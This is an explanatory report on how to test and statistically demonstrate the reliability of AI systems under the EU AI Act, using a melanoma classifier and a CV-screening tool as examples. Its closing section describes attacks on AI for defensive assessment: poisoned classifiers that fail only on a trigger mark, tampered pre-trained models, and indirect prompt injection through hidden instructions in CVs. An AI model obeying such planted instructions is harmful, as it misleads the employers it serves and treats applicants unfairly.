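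The system has to stay the same throughout the test. If the software finds 40 melanomas, misses the next one, and the company retrains the model, the company can't carry the 40 passes forward, because retraining may have changed any of those answers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse the new fault could make the system. Rerunning the 40 photographs would detect some of the damage. But if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a particular set, its score on that set no longer shows how it will do on new patients. Strictly, each new version has to be tested on photographs of melanomas not used in earlier tests.

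Finally, the number of tests needed depends on how reliably failures are recognised. If wrong labels hide one in five missed melanomas, the company needs 74 apparent successes instead of 59 to exclude a miss rate of 5%. Labels that make correct results look like failures are an even bigger problem when the target is low. If 1% of the lesions labelled as melanomas are actually harmless, perfect software, which rightly doesn't flag them, has about a 95% chance of failing a 299-case test that allows no misses. A company can't demonstrate a failure rate much below the error rate of its labels unless it has experts re-examine the apparent failures, and preferably a sample of the apparent successes too.

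For the CV-screening tool, nobody can reliably judge whether a score is right, so the firm cannot test the overall failure rate. It can still use the formula for narrower failures. If it changes only the name on 299 randomly drawn applications and no score changes, it can conclude with 95% confidence that changing the name would alter the score on fewer than 1% of applications. These tests are easy to run, and a computer can check whether a score changed.

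### Extremely low failure rates

For some systems, a failure rate of one in ten thousand would be far too high. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so engineers running one copy continuously would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate.

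Littlewood and Strigini show where such a seemingly excessive requirement comes from. For critical aircraft systems, the usual limit was one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each critical system, and each aircraft has several of these systems.

Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from how quickly debugging improves a program. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to about 0.08% after the sixth. But if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

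Littlewood and Strigini explain that fixing faults improves a program less as testing goes on, because frequent faults show up early and later fixes remove rarer ones. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the estimated average time to failure by a factor of less than four.

They also approach the problem with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no initial opinion, the probability that a system will run for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failure, is

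t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of another billion, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief.

These results concern software that must almost never fail, so they do not excuse the melanoma company from using statistics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that a company that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

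Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time they calculate for the one-in-a-billion target falls to 16 days. But they add that checking whether the answer is right often takes much longer than running the software. The melanoma company's software, for example, could assess 3,000 photographs in five minutes at that speed, but collecting reliable diagnoses for them might take years.

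Another solution is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

A doctor who examines the mole could be such a mechanism. If the software missed 5% of melanomas, the doctor missed 10%, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 0.5%. But experiments with separately written programs found that they tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Both the doctor and the software may miss a pale melanoma, so the company can't multiply the two rates.

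### What driverless cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to road deaths. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles had no higher a death rate, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

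Showing that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If their death rate really were 20% lower, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence, which would take the same fleet around 500 years. If the improvement were only 5%, they would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that autonomous cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

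Driverless fleets are now much larger. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The US death rate has also risen slightly, to 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. At that rate, the zero-failure formula gives a target of about 250 million miles, which Waymo's reported total exceeds.

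This doesn't show that its cars cause fewer deaths. The target applies only if there have been no deaths, and only to one unchanged system on roads like those the national figure covers. Waymo combines results from successive software versions, partly because each version alone would have too little data. Its comparison also leaves out freeways. The company doesn't publish a separate result for deaths, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for statistical significance.

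The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 58. For 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is below 0.03 per million miles, which is less than a seventh of the human benchmark, assuming that benchmark is right.

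Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US institute funded by insurers, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Before that study appeared, Zipper still considered the question open in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026).

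Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. No number of safe miles on city streets could establish how its cars would handle construction zones on a freeway.

### Ways to need fewer tests

Most methods for reducing the number of tests rely on knowing something about where failures occur. With *stratified sampling*, the tester can give difficult classes more than their share of the tests and correct for this with the class weights described earlier. In the earlier example, 1% of images were difficult and had a failure rate of 10%, while the other 99% had a failure rate of 0.1%. The most efficient plan uses about 9% of the tests on difficult images and needs about two-fifths fewer tests than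 a simple random sample to reach the same precision. The company must know each class's share in real use, and it needs rough failure rates from a pilot to choose the plan.

*Importance sampling* uses a weight for each individual test. The tester deliberately draws inputs from a distribution q that contains more of the likely failures than the operational distribution p does. The estimated failure rate is

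F = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × I(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails on input xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. An input that is ten times as common in the test as in real use counts for a tenth as much. The method also works for properties that vary continuously, such as brightness, where there are no natural classes.

Suppose again that 1% of images in use are difficult. The company draws 2,000 test images, half of them difficult. Each difficult image gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The software fails on 100 of the difficult images and none of the ordinary ones, so the estimate is

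F = (100 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 2,000 = 0.1%

A simple random sample of 2,000 images would have contained about 20 difficult images and about two failures. If the software really never fails on ordinary images, a random sample would need more than 100,000 images to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

One failure on an ordinary image would have doubled the estimate by adding 1.98/2,000, or about 0.1 percentage points. With no failures on about 1,000 ordinary images, the company can exclude a failure rate of 0.3% on such images, but not one of 0.2%. The overall rate could therefore plausibly be 0.3% rather than the estimated 0.1%. The company has measured the failure rate on difficult images well, but it still needs to test many ordinary ones to show that it was right about where the failures are.

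*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of very rare failures by working toward them in stages. Suppose one in a million random alterations to a photograph, such as slight noise, would make the software miss a melanoma. The tester tries 1,000 alterations and keeps the 100 that bring the software's score closest to a miss. The tester then creates variants of those 100, keeps only variants that score at least as badly, and again selects the worst tenth. If six stages lead to misses, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs instead of millions.

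Stefan Webb and three colleagues applied this method to neural networks in 2019, and the ISO/IEC draft on robustness lists splitting among its examples. The estimated probability is correct only if the new variants follow the same distribution as the original alterations within the region the tester has reached. The method also assumes that the score worsens gradually on the way to a failure, so the search can miss an isolated pattern on which the software fails suddenly. The result concerns simulated alterations, which may differ from those that phones produce.

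Simulation can speed up tests of self-driving cars in a similar way. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car being tested at critical moments, while otherwise driving normally. They weighted the results to correct for the extra danger, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The weighting depends on a model of how often real drivers make such manoeuvres, and it can't correct for a hazard that the simulator leaves out.

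*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses evidence from outside the test. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues have applied it to road tests of autonomous vehicles. The developer only has to state a part of its prior belief that it can defend, such as "we are 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". The method then assumes the least favourable belief that fits this statement.

Suppose the developer wants to show that the rate is at most p, and was already sure with probability θ that it is at most some lower value ε. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above p. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most p is then at least

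θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With ε at 0.01% and p at 0.1%, a developer who starts out 80% sure that the failure rate is at most ε needs 1,731 failure-free tests to become 95% sure that it is at most p, compared with 2,995 under the basic formula. A developer who starts out 90% sure needs only 830. One who starts out 50% sure needs 3,270, more than the basic formula requires, because the method assumes the worst about how the remaining probability is distributed.

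The assessor should then examine the 80%. A company might support that figure with its record on earlier products. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no initial opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use. Four successes would give 83%. This assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and they found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The company would also have to know that each earlier product had a failure rate below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 failure-free cases per product.

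### What "probabilistic thresholds" can mean

Article 9(8), in the European Commission's consolidated text, doesn't give a confidence level for its thresholds. The simplest reading is that the measured rate must meet the threshold. The ISO/IEC draft's pass rule for tests with known disturbances works the same way.

On this reading, software that finds 19 of 20 melanomas meets a 95% threshold, and so does software that finds 950 of 1,000. But at 95% confidence, the larger test shows that recall is at least about 94%, while the smaller one shows only that it is at least 78%. A small test can also make it easier for a weak product to pass. Software with a true recall of 90% has a 39% chance of finding at least 19 of 20 melanomas, but practically no chance of finding at least 950 of 1,000.

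A threshold can instead apply to a confidence bound. For example, the company might undertake to show, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 90%. If it tests the product on 200 independent melanomas, the product can miss at most 12. A product with a true recall of 90% would pass this test only about 3% of the time, and one with a true recall of 95% would pass about 80% of the time.

Both readings fit the wording of Article 9(8), so the law does not clearly require the bound, even if the bound is easier to defend when the error is a missed cancer. The bound also shows when the evidence about a particular group is weak. In the earlier example, the software found 16 of 20 melanomas on dark skin, so the company could claim with 95% confidence only that recall for that group is at least about 60%.

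The company would have to choose the confidence level in advance as well. Kalra and Paddock note that 95% and 99% are common, but that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. To exclude a miss rate of 5%, the melanoma company would need to test 90 melanomas without a miss at 99% confidence, 59 at 95%, and only 14 at 50%. If it could choose the level after seeing the results, it could turn a failed test into a pass without testing another melanoma.

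## What test coverage can and cannot show

A provider that has looked for edge cases and estimated a failure rate may also want to claim that its tests were thorough. Testers usually express this as *coverage*, the share of some defined set of conditions that a test suite has exercised:

coverage = items that at least one test exercises / all items in the set

A coverage percentage depends on the denominator as much as on the tests. If the melanoma company's test photographs include daylight, bright lamps and dim rooms, they cover 100% of the lighting conditions in its profile. The same photographs may cover only a small part of the combinations of lighting, phone, skin type, age and obstruction. Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't require any particular kind of coverage, so the provider chooses the denominator as well as the tests.

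### Lines of code

Programmers often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during at least one test. A line that no test has run could contain any fault, so low coverage is a useful warning. The measure works for the ordinary parts of the melanoma product, such as the code that checks a photograph's resolution.

Code coverage reveals little about the model. A neural network runs the same code for every photograph, and what it has learned is stored in millions of numbers that the code multiplies and adds. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks for tasks such as recognising digits, steering cars and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of each network's code, and for most networks one input was enough.

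### Neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit in the network that combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. The tester scales the outputs in each layer to between 0 and 1 and picks a threshold. *Neuron coverage* is the share of all neurons whose output exceeds that threshold for at least one test input. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code activated at most 34% of the neurons, and only 0.3% in one image network.

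The idea behind neuron coverage is that different neurons respond to different features, so a neuron that stays inactive may represent something the tests have missed. Pei and colleagues found some support for this in a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit activated 74 neurons in common, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until their outputs differ, which means at least one of them is wrong. It also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests did not. It found thousands of errors, including one in which a network steered a car into a guardrail when the picture of the road was slightly darker.

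These errors are not good evidence for neuron coverage, because DeepXplore was also searching directly for disagreements. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal made the altered images more varied but reduced the number of disagreements, for example from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues argue that variety matters more than the count, because many errors can have the same cause. That is reasonable, but full neuron coverage is also easy to reach with too few starting inputs to justify trust in, for example, dermatology software. DeepXplore reached it in under four minutes for every network, starting from at most 35 inputs, although for the image networks the researchers left out some layers that were hard to activate.

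In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues examined whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They took two standard algorithms that slightly alter images to make a network fail, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They used these to generate 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks. They then compared each suite's neuron coverage with how often its images caused a failure.

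Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, with 44 of 64 results negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a test, though they don't call it useless. The failures they studied all came from algorithms designed to mislead the network, so the experiment doesn't settle whether neuron coverage helps to find ordinary problems, such as hair across a mole. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that early success in finding faults probably came from the tools' search for misleading inputs rather than from high coverage.

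Researchers have since proposed many other coverage measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes measures based on combinations of neurons, clusters of outputs and paths through several layers. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six measures for the same tests. A provider could easily report whichever is highest. Even with one measure, the threshold makes a large difference. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 lowers coverage from 67% to 17%.

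One prominent newer measure, called NLC, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that it has no maximum, so testers cannot convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. It can also fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron outputs +10 for one input and −10 for another, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the test set still includes the original two inputs.

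NLC deals with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tester starts with +5 and −5, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. If the tester starts with +10 and −10, the score stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. They also argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a test set made up entirely of edge cases may find many faults while covering little of normal use.

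The latest results concern language models, which matter for the CV tool if it contains one. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with added noise. The measures were better at recognising variety, reflecting how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations and how evenly they were spread across categories in 30. Using neuron coverage to guide how tests were generated produced 4.56% more misleading inputs according to the abstract and 3.35% more according to the introduction. Ren and colleagues conclude that such measures can help to assess simple diversity but do little to reveal errors.

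Low neuron coverage may be a reason to ask whether the test inputs are too similar, but an assessor shouldn't accept high coverage as evidence that the software works.

### Requirements, scenarios and the intended domain

Other measures count things that doctors and assessors can recognise. *Requirements coverage* is the share of written requirements that have at least one test. If the melanoma company has 80 requirements and has tested 76, its coverage is 95%, and an assessor can ask about the other four. This is a good way to find claims the company forgot to test, including those in a brochure. But "finds melanomas on all skin types" and "shows the result within five seconds" each count as one requirement, and the company could count either as tested after using a single photograph.

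*Scenario coverage* counts the sequences of events that have been tested. For example, a doctor takes a blurred photograph, the app rejects it, the doctor takes another, and the connection drops before the result arrives. Testing this sequence might reveal that the app then shows the previous patient's result, which testing photographs separately would not. But a list of scenarios has no natural end. A company that has tested all 50 scenarios on its list has 100% coverage. If a careful engineer adds 50 more, coverage falls to 50%, although the company has tested as much as before.

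*Domain coverage* refers to the inputs and conditions in the intended domain. The ISO/IEC draft on robustness requires tests to cover this domain "as much as possible" and requires the tester to check each part against its threshold. The draft also requires tests of "meaningful combinations" of disturbances, but it gives no percentage and no rule for deciding which combinations are meaningful.

The melanoma company's earlier profile had three kinds of light, two groups of phones, three skin types, three age bands and three kinds of obstruction (including none), which makes 162 combinations. A test set with no photographs from older phones can cover at most half of these combinations, although it omits only 10% of the photographs taken in use. A test set with no light skin can cover up to two thirds, although it omits 60% of the photographs taken in use.

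If each combination is weighted by how often it occurs, a test set with no dark skin could have up to 92% coverage while providing no evidence about patients with dark skin. The company should report both weighted and unweighted coverage and list the combinations it has not tested.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose the company now divides each of the five attributes into four values. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and finding a melanoma for each would be very hard. *Combinatorial testing* aims only to include every combination of values for any two attributes, or any three, or generally any *t*. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define *t-way coverage* as the share of all valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a data set.

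There are 10 ways to choose two of the five attributes, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 pairs. One photograph includes 10 of them. For instance, a photograph of dark skin taken with an old phone in a dim room includes dark skin with an old phone, dark skin with a dim room, and an old phone with a dim room, plus seven pairs involving the patient's age or an obstruction.

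Sixteen photographs are enough to cover all 160 pairs if no pair appears twice. Mathematicians call such an arrangement an *orthogonal array*. Fewer photographs can't cover every pair, because light and phone alone have 16 pairs and each photograph includes only one of them. The table shows the coverage of such a set with different denominators.

| What the company counts | Number in total | Number covered | Coverage |
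|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Pairs | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| Combinations of three values | 640 | 160 | 25% |
| Combinations of four values | 1,280 | 80 | 6.3% |
| Combinations of all five values | 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |

The company could truthfully report coverage of either 100% or 1.6%, but neither figure measures how often the software fails. The company chose the 16 photographs deliberately. Even if they were a random sample of use, 16 passes would rule out only failure rates of about 17% or more at 95% confidence. Each pair also appears in only one test, so if the software misses 10% of melanomas on dark skin in dim rooms, it still has a 90% chance of passing the test that includes this pair.

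To rule out a failure rate of 1% in every combination, the company would need 299 tests per combination, all without a failure, or 306,176 tests in total. At 2 melanomas per 1,000 lesions, general practitioners would have to photograph about 153 million lesions to collect that many melanomas, even if melanomas were spread evenly over the combinations. Even then, if the software failed on exactly 1% of inputs in every combination, about 51 of the 1,024 combinations would pass by chance.

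### How many conditions a fault involves

The case for testing pairs of conditions rests on evidence about ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) uses the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes. Testing all pairs would reveal this fault because it involves two conditions.

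A study of 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States indicates how many conditions real faults involve. Of 342 recalls of devices controlled by software, 109 had enough information to determine the number of conditions. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of these faults, and the most complex one involved four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

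This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, giving 10²⁰ combinations. About 20,000 tests could include every combination of four values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page by the US standards institute where Kuhn works, calls the pattern the *interaction rule*. It describes testing all combinations of four to six values as "effectively exhaustive", but says this is not guaranteed to find every defect.

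The study of recalls had to leave out two thirds of the cases, which may include more of the complicated ones. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found that bugs that are harder to reproduce tend to involve more interacting conditions. Kuhn and colleagues limit their claim to software that has few possible values per input and doesn't depend on complex sequences of events.

*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reported much less encouraging results for software that controls trains. Tests of all pairs of values detected 52% of the planted faults, and tests of all combinations of four values detected only 60%. Planted faults may differ from natural ones, and including the timing of inputs might have improved the tests.

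It is doubtful that the interaction rule also applies to learned models, though Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) found some support for it. They trained three kinds of fairly simple model on three data sets, about incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer, and looked for the smallest group of features that determined each prediction. For most predictions, a subset of the features was enough. But these models received a short list of facts about each case, whereas a skin classifier receives millions of pixel values. "Dim room" is a person's description of the photograph, not one of the classifier's inputs.

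Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that many software faults occur every time the right combination appears, so a test suite needs to include it only once. A learned model's behaviour, however, depends on how often a combination appeared in its training data. In their small experiment, making some combinations more common than others sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data didn't always help. The melanoma company should therefore report how many melanomas it tested for each pair of conditions and how many the software found, because marking a pair as covered doesn't show whether it was tested on one melanoma or a hundred.

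Cody and colleagues show that combinations can still be useful. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether its shape was closed, how dark it was, and its place on a map of similar images made with the help of another network. Accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% on those rotated by 90 degrees. The share of pairs of attribute values in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose from 0% to 28%.

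Comparing pairs also helped to pick out difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in its training data, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair. The melanoma company could use this method to find photographs that deserve extra tests, even if it bought the model from a supplier and has no access to its internals.

Cody and colleagues say their results refute the claim that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. But the correlation disappeared when they left out the map, because the other attributes hardly change when a digit is rotated. They knew what kind of attribute they needed because they had rotated the images themselves. But a company whose software fails under yellow lamps may not have thought to record the colour of the light.

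### Estimating what nobody has seen

A log of real use can reveal roughly how much is still missing. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next input will be of a type that has not appeared before:

probability of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of inputs seen

If 40 of 10,000 logged inputs are each the only one of their type, about 0.4% of future inputs will be of types not yet seen. This is because an input picked at random from the log has a 0.4% chance of being of a type that appears nowhere else in the log, and the next input to arrive should have about the same chance of being of a new type. If another 20 types appear exactly twice, the estimate's margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points.

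The answer depends heavily on how the company defines a type. These invented figures all describe the same log of 10,000 photographs:

| Photographs are of the same type if they share | Photographs of a type seen only once | Estimated share of future photographs of unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of light | 0 | 0% |
| All five attributes | 40 | 0.4% |
| All five attributes, the part of the body and the camera distance | 900 | 9% |
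| Every pixel | 10,000 | 100% |

If the types were very broad, the company would conclude that it has seen everything, and if they were very narrow, it would conclude that it has seen almost nothing. Neither conclusion is useful, so the types should distinguish conditions that could plausibly change the software's answer. The company should define them before it looks at the result.

By this estimate, even if the software failed on every photograph of an unseen type, its overall failure rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. That is reassuring if the company's limit is 5%, but not if it is 0.1%. The estimate depends on the log resembling future use, as any test sample must.

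Coverage can be good across all photographs but poor for melanomas. A log of 10,000 lesions may contain only 20 melanomas. If 12 of them have a combination of attributes that no other melanoma in the log shares, then about 60% of future melanomas will have a combination that the company has never seen in a melanoma. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it is a good reason to collect more melanoma photographs from other sources.

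### Why full coverage can't be demonstrated

A provider might still hope to show that its tests cover everything that matters. The argument that this is impossible has four premises:

1. The system can receive far more different inputs than anyone can test.
2. Testers therefore have to group inputs into classes and test only some inputs from each class.
3. The system may treat inputs in the same class differently, so a pass on one doesn't guarantee a pass on the others.
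4. People choose the attributes that define the classes, and they may overlook one that matters.

It follows that no test suite can demonstrate that it covers every condition that matters.

The number of possible colour photographs of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has over seven million digits, so no firm can test an image system on all of them. But if a CV filter applies hand-written rules to an applicant's choices from five menus with four options each, its developer can test all 1,024 possible applications. This is full coverage, provided that the filter always gives the same answer to the same application.

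Grouping inputs can mislead testers because a neural network may treat members of the same class differently, as happened with the car that hit the guardrail after a slight darkening of the picture. The ISO/IEC draft notes that formal methods, which use mathematical proofs, can provide guarantees that its statistical methods can't. A proof might establish, for example, that changing the brightness of a certain photograph by up to 2% never alters the software's answer. But it would cover only small changes to that photograph, not every photograph taken in a dim room.

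The risk of overlooking an attribute is the hardest to remove, because tests based on a list can't show that the list is complete. A company may find missing attributes through logs and incident reports, but it can never be sure it has found them all.

The argument therefore succeeds for the melanoma classifier, but the company can still estimate an overall failure rate. A random sample from real use contains unlisted conditions roughly as often as they occur, so if the classifier passes all 299 randomly sampled cases, the company can exclude an overall failure rate of 1%, however many types of photograph exist. Such a sample can't establish how well the software performs in a particular rare condition.

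A provider doesn't need to prove full coverage to give an assessor something worth checking. It can show which conditions it considered, which it tested, and which it left out and why. The stress-testing check proposed by Buscemi and colleagues doesn't set a required percentage of coverage either.

Suppose the melanoma company doesn't support its oldest group of phones in the dimmest light. That excludes 64 of the 1,024 combinations, leaving 960. The company has tested at least one melanoma in 410 of them, or 43%, and has covered all 159 remaining pairs. It lists the 550 untested combinations and explains that most are too rare for it to have found a melanoma. An assessor can check these statements against the test data and ask for more tests where an untested combination seems likely to cause harm.

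The assessor should also examine the list of attributes, because leaving one out is the easiest way to raise coverage. If a dermatologist notices that tattoos are missing from the possible obstructions, the company should add them. The number of combinations in the domain then rises from 960 to 1,200, and coverage falls from 43% to 34%, although the company has not removed any tests.

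## Testing against deliberate attack

The failure rates in earlier sections describe inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose the melanoma classifier finds 950 of 1,000 melanomas in ordinary photographs. The company adds slight random changes to each photograph and sees no difference, because only one such change in a million causes a miss. An attacker who can search through the possible changes might still find one that causes a miss for 400 of those 950 melanomas, which would lower the detection rate from 95% to 55%.

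The random test and the attack measure different things:

random failure rate = P(the system fails on x + δ, for a randomly drawn δ)

attack failure rate = P(there is some permitted δ for which the system fails on x + δ)

Here x is an input from real use and δ is a change to it. If the random changes come from the permitted range, the failure rate under attack is at least as high as the rate under random changes, and it can be far higher.

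Failed attacks are also weaker evidence than passed random tests. If 299 randomly drawn inputs all pass, the tester can exclude a failure rate of 1% or more. If one attack fails on 299 randomly drawn photographs, the tester can likewise exclude a success rate of 1% or more, but only for that attack. Other attacks may succeed more often, and the next attacker won't pick a method at random from those the tester has tried.

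Attacks can also become common quickly. A previously unknown trick for raising a CV's score may spread within days through a popular video, and nobody could have predicted from logs of past applications how often applicants would use it.

### What Article 15(5) covers

Article 15(5), in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack on AI.

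| Category in the Act | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Someone adds wrongly labelled moles to a public archive that the melanoma company uses |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating a pre-trained component | The company builds on a downloaded image model that someone has tampered with |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Shaping an input so that the model makes a mistake | An applicant hides text in a CV |
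| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting information about the training data or the model | An outsider works out that a certain patient's photograph was in the training data |
| Model flaws | Not defined | See below |

An ordinary test set may fail to detect poisoning. A poisoned classifier can work normally on every photograph except those that contain a certain mark, and a random sample will almost certainly include no such photographs. The company therefore also has to check where its data and components came from. Confidentiality attacks don't affect accuracy, but they matter for a medical product because a photograph's presence in a melanoma archive can reveal a diagnosis.

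Nolte and colleagues find no established meaning for "model flaws" in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a coding error, whereas the attacks the Act lists work on models that function as designed. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term to mean any flaw that lets someone exploit a weakness specific to AI.

To identify such weaknesses, they propose imagining the same product with hand-written rules in place of the model. If the weakness disappears, it is specific to AI. A stolen clinic password would work either way, so it is an ordinary security problem. But this test gives an odd result for the CV tool. Hidden instructions that mislead a language model would count as specific to AI, but hidden keywords would not, because they can also fool a simple keyword filter. The provider should test for both, since the general duty in Article 15(5) covers any system vulnerability.

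Nolte and colleagues also argue that the Act can't require complete protection. Nobody can anticipate every type of attack, and attackers keep adapting to defences.

### What the draft standard asks of providers

The draft European standard on this subject, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It covers only security problems specific to AI, while conventional standards cover servers, networks and passwords.

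Under the draft, a provider starts from the system's circumstances and identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them, and the resulting risks. The provider then selects measures for each category in Article 15(5), tests them and documents the work. The clauses on testing cover poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and *red-team testing*, in which people act as attackers. They also cover the criteria for passing and what the tester assumes the attacker knows.

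CEN-CENELEC accepts that no provider can eliminate every risk and that the standard offers no guarantee against all attacks. If a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible, since some defences suit images but not text. It also gives a provider an easy excuse, so an assessor should ask what the provider tried before deciding that a technique wasn't attainable.

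The draft's definitions affect what a provider has to test. An adversarial example contains a *small* change to a typical input, but "model evasion" is not limited to small changes, so a provider that tests only tiny changes to pixels has not covered all of model evasion. CEN-CENELEC also defines *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system later processes, such as a document. This is relevant to a CV tool that contains a language model.

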